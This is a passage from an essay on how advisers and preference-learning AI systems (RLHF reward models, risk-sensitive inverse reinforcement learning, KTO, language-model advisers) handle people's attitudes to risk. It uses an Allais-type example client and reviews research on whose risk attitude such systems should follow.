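An adviser can't use the argument to decide which choice to overturn, because the pump would stop if the client preferred either S2 to R2 or R1 to S1. A client who foresees the change of mind and has no contract available to buy ends up with S2, but only because they can't commit to R2.

Repair isn't always cheaper than being exploited, either. The trader can never charge a client who looks ahead more than R2 is worth to them over S2, which is about 57 off the prize under the weighting formula. An adviser who replaces R2 with S2 makes the client lose that much, by the client's present standards, every time the choice comes up, whether or not there is a trader. A client who ignores the change of mind can lose more, but foresight prevents those larger losses without changing the client's preferences. Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on how often people lose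 money, since possible exploitation is enough to show irrationality. But an adviser deciding what would help a client has to consider how likely a trader's offers are.

The argument gives a client little practical reason for repair if they face one-off choices or can easily commit to a plan. It gives a stronger reason to an agent that makes many decisions in stages, plans afresh after every piece of news and cannot bind itself, because such an agent will keep abandoning its own plans or using resources to protect them. One commenter in the forum debate asked whether agents that obey independence would gradually gain control of more resources in a free market. Another replied that this depends on the measure, since agents that maximise expected resources do well if we count expected resources.

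An adviser can also bind the client to a plan. The client chooses R2 before the draw, and the adviser carries it out without charge. They should agree beforehand whether a later request for the sure 3,000 cancels the instruction. To test whether the client needs this help, the adviser can run the two-stage game for small sums, record the client's plan, and let the client revise it after surviving the first stage. Only a client who repeatedly plans to gamble and then switches to the safe payment needs the help, because the money pump exploits that switch.

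## Software that learns risk attitudes from human choices

Software that learns what people want from their choices increasingly does the adviser's job. Most of these systems repair preferences in a way that nobody deliberately chose. The standard training method assumes that people maximise expected utility with some random error, so it can treat the client's choice of R2 as an error even if the client makes it every time.

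### The repair inside a reward model

Developers often fit language models to people's preferences by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it, the developer first fits a reward model, a function that gives each option a score, to a record of pairwise comparisons. The developer then trains the system to earn as high a score as possible, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model,

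P(a person prefers y to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic curve. This is the additive noise model that economists use for choices between lotteries, under another name.

If r scores whole lotteries, it can put S1 above R1 and R2 above S2 without any conflict. A reward model does this when it scores written answers, one of which recommends R2. The repair comes in when r scores outcomes and the system values a lottery by its average score, as an agent does when it plans under uncertainty by maximising expected reward. The scores are then utilities. Give nothing a score of 0, 4,000 a score of β and 3,000 a score of βv, so that a larger β means less noise. Then

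P(S1 over R1) = σ(g)

P(S2 over R2) = σ(g/4)

where g = β(v − 0.80).

Suppose the data contain one choice of S1 over R1 and one of R2 over S2. These choices are most likely when g is about 1.7, which puts v above 0.80. The fitted model gives S1 a probability of 85% and R2 39%, so the choice of R2 looks like an ordinary error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the next step, optimisation, relies only on the reward model. Noise therefore has no role in that step, and the trained system picks S2 every time.

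Each choice of S1 influences the fit more than each choice of R2 because the utility gap is four times as large in the first pair. The fitted v falls below 0.80 only if the data contain more than four choices of R2 for every choice of S1. The table shows the fitted v for a client who always chooses S1 and R2, with β set at 10, roughly the noise assumed for the client earlier.

| Choices of S1 for each choice of R2 | Fitted v | Choice overturned | 50% chance of 3,000 or 42% chance of 4,000 |
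|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.97 | R2 | The 50% chance |
| 1 to 2 | 0.89 | R2 | The 50% chance |
| 1 to 4 | 0.80 | Neither (both pairs tie) | The 42% chance |
| 1 to 8 | 0.65 | S1 | The 42% chance |

The client has the same preferences in every row, and only the mix of questions changes. A different β would change the values of v but not the four-to-one threshold. Asking other questions would also change the estimate of v. A learner that varied the chance of 4,000 against a sure 3,000 would find no violation and return a v of 0.94. One that asked only about a 25% chance of 3,000 would return 0.75 if the client gives extra weight to the worst 6% of possibilities, or 0.79 under the weighting formula used earlier.

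If the client repeats the same two choices a hundred times, the fit still gives R2 a probability of 39%, even though the client took it every time. Anyone who compared the predictions with the record would notice the error, but the training doesn't require that check.

Developers usually pool many people's answers, which can hide the pattern further. Fitted to the 1979 figures, where 80% chose S1 and 35% chose S2, the model predicts 75% and 57%. A system trained on it would recommend S2 to a group in which 65% preferred R2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that this kind of fit can act as a hidden social welfare function, an unexamined rule for combining different people's preferences. The survey adds that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the system on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. Pairwise comparisons may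 not even reveal the mixture of preferences in a group, since *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying it requires rankings of three or more options.

### Learners with a model of risk

A developer can instead build an attitude to risk into the learner. Much of this work belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person is risk-neutral, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, though in earlier experiments these errors shrank as the model improved.

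*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) presented an early alternative that used coherent risk measures. These turn an uncertain cost into a single number, which can be the average, the worst case or something in between. In a driving simulator, the method predicted participants' actions more accurately than a model based on average cost, especially when their own car was in significant danger.

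One measure of this kind fits the example client. It values a lottery at 80% of its average payment plus 20% of the average over its worst 6% of possibilities. S1 is then worth 3,000 and R1 2,560, while R2 is worth 640 and S2 600. This measure is another form of the risk function that fitted the client under Buchak's theory. Software that learned and applied it would keep the client's choices of S1 and R2 without repairing them.

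Roboticists have also used prospect theory to predict human partners' choices, as Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) did in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. Their user studies supported the model over the usual assumption that people are rational apart from noise. Their example is a choice between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. They call the common preference for the $100 suboptimal because the gamble pays $104 on average. But a person can prefer the $100 without violating any axiom, so predicting this choice well doesn't show that it is an error to correct.

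In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) built prospect theory into the Bradley–Terry model. Their simulated robot moves among pedestrians by choosing one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They ran each action 50 times to find its range of outcomes, then had simulated users compare the actions. One learner assumed expected utility, while the other estimated the reward together with the user's loss aversion and probability weighting.

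When the users followed prospect theory, the second learner made substantially better choices by the users' own standard, and its choices improved steadily with more data. When the users followed expected utility, the simpler learner did better because it had fewer quantities to estimate. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested this with people, and their learner had an advantage because it assumed the theory that generated the answers.

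Their explanation is that the expected-utility learner mistakes an attitude to risk for a difference in value. With their first set of parameters, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 5.7%, and loss aversion multiplies that by 2.25. Leaving aside the curvature of the value function, the expected-utility learner can match this only by treating the loss as about 13 times as bad as it is. For a 50% chance, the factor is about 2. No single penalty for a collision fits both cases, so a reward learned from rare dangers will make the robot too cautious about common ones.

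After the second learner separates the reward from the weights, a developer still has to choose a repair. They can discard the weights and maximise expected reward, which is the correction health economists proposed in 2001, or keep the weights and choose as the user would. Tung and colleagues score the learners by how well they reproduce the user's choices, which favours keeping the weights.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) also borrows from prospect theory, but uses it to train a language model on single answers that people have marked good or bad, rather than on comparisons between answers. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to improve factual accuracy, defines an answer's reward as the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. The training then values that reward as a gain or a loss relative to a baseline. In *Aligning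 Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), which adapts KTO to image generators, the baseline is the average divergence between the two models across prompts.

In the experiments in *KTO* (2024), the method performed as well as or better than methods that use comparisons. The paper also concludes that no training objective is best in every setting. But the training averages the values of answers without probability weighting and doesn't estimate how a particular user feels about lotteries. A model trained with KTO could recommend either S2 or R2, and the method's name is no reason to expect the model to respect or correct the client's attitude to risk.

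### How language models choose and advise

A language model can also advise on lotteries without a separate model of the client, so its own attitudes to risk matter. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They excluded 25 that gave overly noisy answers or couldn't handle the tasks. The more capable models had more coherent attitudes to risk.

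When the top prize was $10, many of the remaining models calculated the average payments and chose the lottery with the higher one. For the example client, this rule would select R1 and R2, which reverses the choice of S1 without any evidence about the client. The models showed distinct risk attitudes only when prizes were about $1,000 or more. The client's sums are that large, so the answer can depend on which model the client uses.

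Those lottery answers did not predict how risky the models' advice to people was, but their answers to a psychological survey about activities such as skydiving and whitewater rafting did. To measure the advice, Fish and colleagues collected 508 real dilemmas from 254 people, such as whether to pay for training in a new career, and had another model judge which replies were riskier. Most of Anthropic's models gave fairly bold answers on the survey and cautious ones on lotteries. A developer who tested a model only on lotteries would therefore learn little about how risky its career advice is.

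Fish and colleagues also checked whether the advice followed the user's risk attitude. In 44,196 replies, the model's own survey score predicted how often it recommended the riskier option (coefficient 0.051, standard error 0.023). The coefficient for the user's score was not distinguishable from zero (0.032, standard error 0.024). But the two coefficients are close, so the result doesn't prove that the models ignored the user. The models saw only the user's written dilemma, which may have revealed little about the user's attitude.

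Ellis and Huang (2026) found in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that giving the model more information about the user helps. They asked 267 people to make 13 choices between lotteries, including common-ratio and Allais-type problems, and then to write instructions for an AI agent. Claude Opus 4.5 used either the choices or the instructions to predict each person's answers to 13 new problems. The table shows how often each method was right.

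| Information used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Expected utility with logistic noise, fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Two well-chosen answers were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. People whose choices showed more Allais-type patterns were harder to predict by either method. Each extra pattern lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points with instructions and by 2.6 with choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more to explain, since they must describe both how they value money and how they weight chances.

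A fitted expected-utility model did as well as the language model, and prospect theory did about the same. This supports using expected utility for rough forecasts, but it doesn't support the repair for someone like the example client. An average over 13 problems can hide an error that recurs in one kind of problem. The new Allais-type problems also offered a 95% chance of the safe prize instead of certainty, which may have weakened the effect that separates the theories.

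The instructions that Claude wrote used the words "expected" and "value" seven times more often than people's own instructions did, while people used "highest" and "chance" five times more often. A client who approves a summary written in terms of expected value may therefore be accepting a repair to their preferences without noticing it.

Using a language model to stand in for the client is riskier still. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated lottery choices with real people's. For respondents in Nanjing and Hong Kong, simulations in Chinese were further from the real answers than simulations in English, even though Chinese was closer to their everyday language.

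### What choices cannot settle

Better data and models leave one problem untouched. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair with

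p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour π whatever the reward is. The same choices could therefore come from a client who wants money and chooses well or from one who wants to lose money and chooses badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, which is how scientists usually escape such problems, makes this one worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. In one very short description, the client values nothing and just behaves this way. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the client does, which makes every action perfectly rational. A realistic account of the client's goals and biases takes a longer program than either. A little extra code can also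 reverse both the goals and the planner in any realistic account, which leaves the behaviour unchanged but turns everything the client wanted into something they wanted to avoid.

This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first theorem, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language, which has no agreed definition. But the example client shows the problem without relying on program length. The weights in the rank-dependent formula could be mistakes or, as Buchak argues, part of a reasonable attitude to risk that a repair should leave alone. Both interpretations predict the same choice between every pair of lotteries, so even an unlimited record of choices can't provide evidence for one over the other.

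Choices can still rule out some explanations. Repeated questions can distinguish random error from a stable preference, and two ticket tables can test for regret. Choosing among the remaining explanations requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a judgement about which parts of the behaviour count as mistakes. People constantly make such judgements about each other, and often agree. A developer could count a choice as a mistake if the client disowns it on reflection. This rule uses evidence beyond the choices themselves, but the developer still has to decide that the client's reflection should determine what counts as a mistake.

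### Whose attitude to risk should decide

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) examines how an AI agent should treat the risk attitudes of the person it acts for. The OpenAI-funded paper contrasts two kinds of system. A proxy agent represents its user, like an assistant who sends emails in someone's name, and should take risks as the user would. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or gives users a few options, much as a pension provider offers a few portfolios.

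The right model for a client depends partly on why their risk attitude matters to them. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious saver whose adviser secretly gambles the savings and wins. If the saver is cautious only to make sure they have enough money, they have lost nothing they value. If they care about not being exposed to the risk, the adviser has harmed them even though the bet paid off. Similarly, a client who wants S1 only as a way to get good outcomes might accept a tool that reliably does better, but one who wants to avoid the risk itself needs a proxy.

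Deferring to a person's risk attitudes isn't always simple, even for software that acts as their proxy, because those attitudes can conflict. A saver may be cautious about each investment and also about being poor in retirement, but making the safe choice each year can make a poor retirement more likely. In historical figures that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 grew to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest loss along the way was 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44.4% in the aggressive one. Software that copied the saver's reaction to each year's risk could therefore work against their larger aim of having enough money in retirement.

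Developers can also combine the approaches. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements, with complete deference to the user at one end and one fixed attitude for everyone at the other. In between, a developer could rule out reckless settings, start from a default that adjusts partway towards the user, or vary the software's caution with the stakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues also advise against assuming that any formal theory of risk correctly describes users, because people's answers depend on how they are asked and hypothetical choices don't predict real ones. This is a reason not to settle too early on a single value of v for the example client.

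Developers also have their own reason to prefer a particular repair. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* illustrates this with a rescue service that can attend only one of two accidents. At the first, it would save one person for certain. At the second, it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. But a developer who programs the service decides a hundred such cases at once. Always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 people the cautious rule would save, so caution in each case seems unreasonable from the developer's position.

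The right design depends on whether the system acts for each user or for whoever controls all the copies, a question Thoma calls the moral proxy problem. If it acts for users, people who reasonably disagree about risk should be able to choose their own settings. A fixed setting would also subject users to decisions they would never have made. But if every user chooses caution, the total result will almost certainly be worse, and it seems unfair to blame the developer for that. Thoma finds serious drawbacks to both approaches and doesn't offer a general answer.

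Expected utility theory rules out inconsistent attitudes to risk without identifying which ones to change, as the abstract of Thoma's Global Priorities Institute talk, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out. The developer's perspective does identify which of the example client's choices to change. If a developer has 1,000 such clients, whose gambles are independent, always choosing R1 pays them about 3.2 million in total, compared with 3 million for S1. The chance that R1 pays less in total is below one in ten thousand. R2 also pays more than S2 on average, so the developer would keep R2 and change S1 to R1.

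But about 200 of those clients would get nothing, and the gains of the other 800 wouldn't help them. Lives saved by a public service add up in a way that money paid to separate people doesn't. The argument is stronger if the developer shares the winnings. It could take R1 for everyone and guarantee each client 3,100, with only about a 2% chance that the winnings wouldn't cover it. Every client would then get more than under S1 without taking a risk. Without such an arrangement, the total is a poor reason to gamble with any one client's 3,000.

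The calculation also assumes that the gambles are independent. If one event, such as a market crash, decides all 1,000, there is a 20% chance that every client gets nothing. It assumes, too, that gambling is clearly better on average. Thoma considers a version of the rescue case in which the gamble has a 34% chance of saving three people. Over a hundred accidents, taking that gamble each time still has nearly an even chance of saving fewer people than the cautious rule.

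A client can delegate some decisions and keep others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that letting an AI system decide everything requires near-perfect agreement on values, but that delegating particular kinds of problem can make sense with only moderate agreement if the system knows more or can do more. The example client could safely delegate choices that come out the same for every v between 0.75 and 0.94, such as a 50% chance of 3,000 against a 30% chance of 4,000. The choice between S1 and R1 doesn't qualify because it depends on where v falls in that range.

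### Asking the user

The system can ask the person about the remaining choices, and many people seem to want this. In a survey covering 45 everyday and work tasks, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people would let AI do much of a task but often wanted to keep the right to approve it or make the final decision. Willingness to delegate varied a lot between tasks, so a single setting for how often to ask is unlikely to suit every task.

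Each question takes the user's time and attention, which may be worth more than the error it prevents. With v at 0.94, the system chooses a 50% chance of 3,000 although the client would rather have a 42% chance of 4,000. If the client gives extra weight to the worst 6% of possibilities, that mistake is equivalent to losing a 4.5% chance of 4,000, or 180 on average. The loss is smaller under the weighting formula. If the prizes were 3 and 4 dollars and the client had the same attitude, the loss would be about 18 cents, probably less than most people would pay to avoid an interruption.

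A system can learn risk attitudes faster by choosing its questions well. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) had a learner ask for help in the situations most likely to reveal the unknown limits of an expert's attitude to risk, and it learned faster and with less variation. Letting users decide how to inform the system is less reliable. Ellis and Huang asked people whether an agent should use their past choices or their written instructions. When one method was better, 56% picked it, which was not reliably more than chance.

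The choice of question can also determine the answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately tried to bring people's answers into line with the model that a learning algorithm assumes. Subjects learned the rules and scoring of a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries, then compared pairs of routes. One model assumes that people prefer the route that has earned more points so far. The other, which the researchers call regret, assumes that they prefer the route with fewer poor decisions, whatever it has earned. (This is unrelated to regret over a forgone prize.)

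Changing only the question had a small effect. When the experimenters asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", answers moved towards the points model. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards the other model, but the shift wasn't statistically significant. Each version had only nine subjects. In a game with an element of chance, another wording moved people significantly towards a model the experimenters hadn't intended. Training people to calculate what a model required had much stronger effects, though for one model the effect disappeared when the game changed.

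When people teach a system about lotteries, it matters whether they are judging the decision or its outcome. A person who sees R1 pay nothing may mark the choice as bad because of the result, even if they would take the same gamble again. The system would then mistake bad luck for a dislike of the gamble. Asking about the decision avoids this, but it may also lead the person to answer as they think a sensible chooser would.

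Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intended to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They had taught their subjects the scoring, so they could check whether the system learned the right reward. Nobody can make that check for the example client, whose true v is in dispute. If a developer trained clients to compare average utilities, their answers would probably satisfy independence more often, and the learner would fit them better. But the better fit would not show whether the clients had understood what they wanted or had learned to give the answers that the software's model assumes.

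The layout of a question can favour one repair even when its content stays the same. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects chose R2 from a plain list, but most chose the safer option in the two-stage version. A system that always uses the two-stage form will mostly record S1 with S2 and find no violation. A system that also explains the choice has more influence, since a single written argument moved many of the Osnabrück subjects towards or away from the axiom. A developer can limit this influence by showing both layouts, alternating their order, and recording the exact wording with each answer. Someone reviewing the system's advice could then see whether the client's preference depended on how the question was presented.
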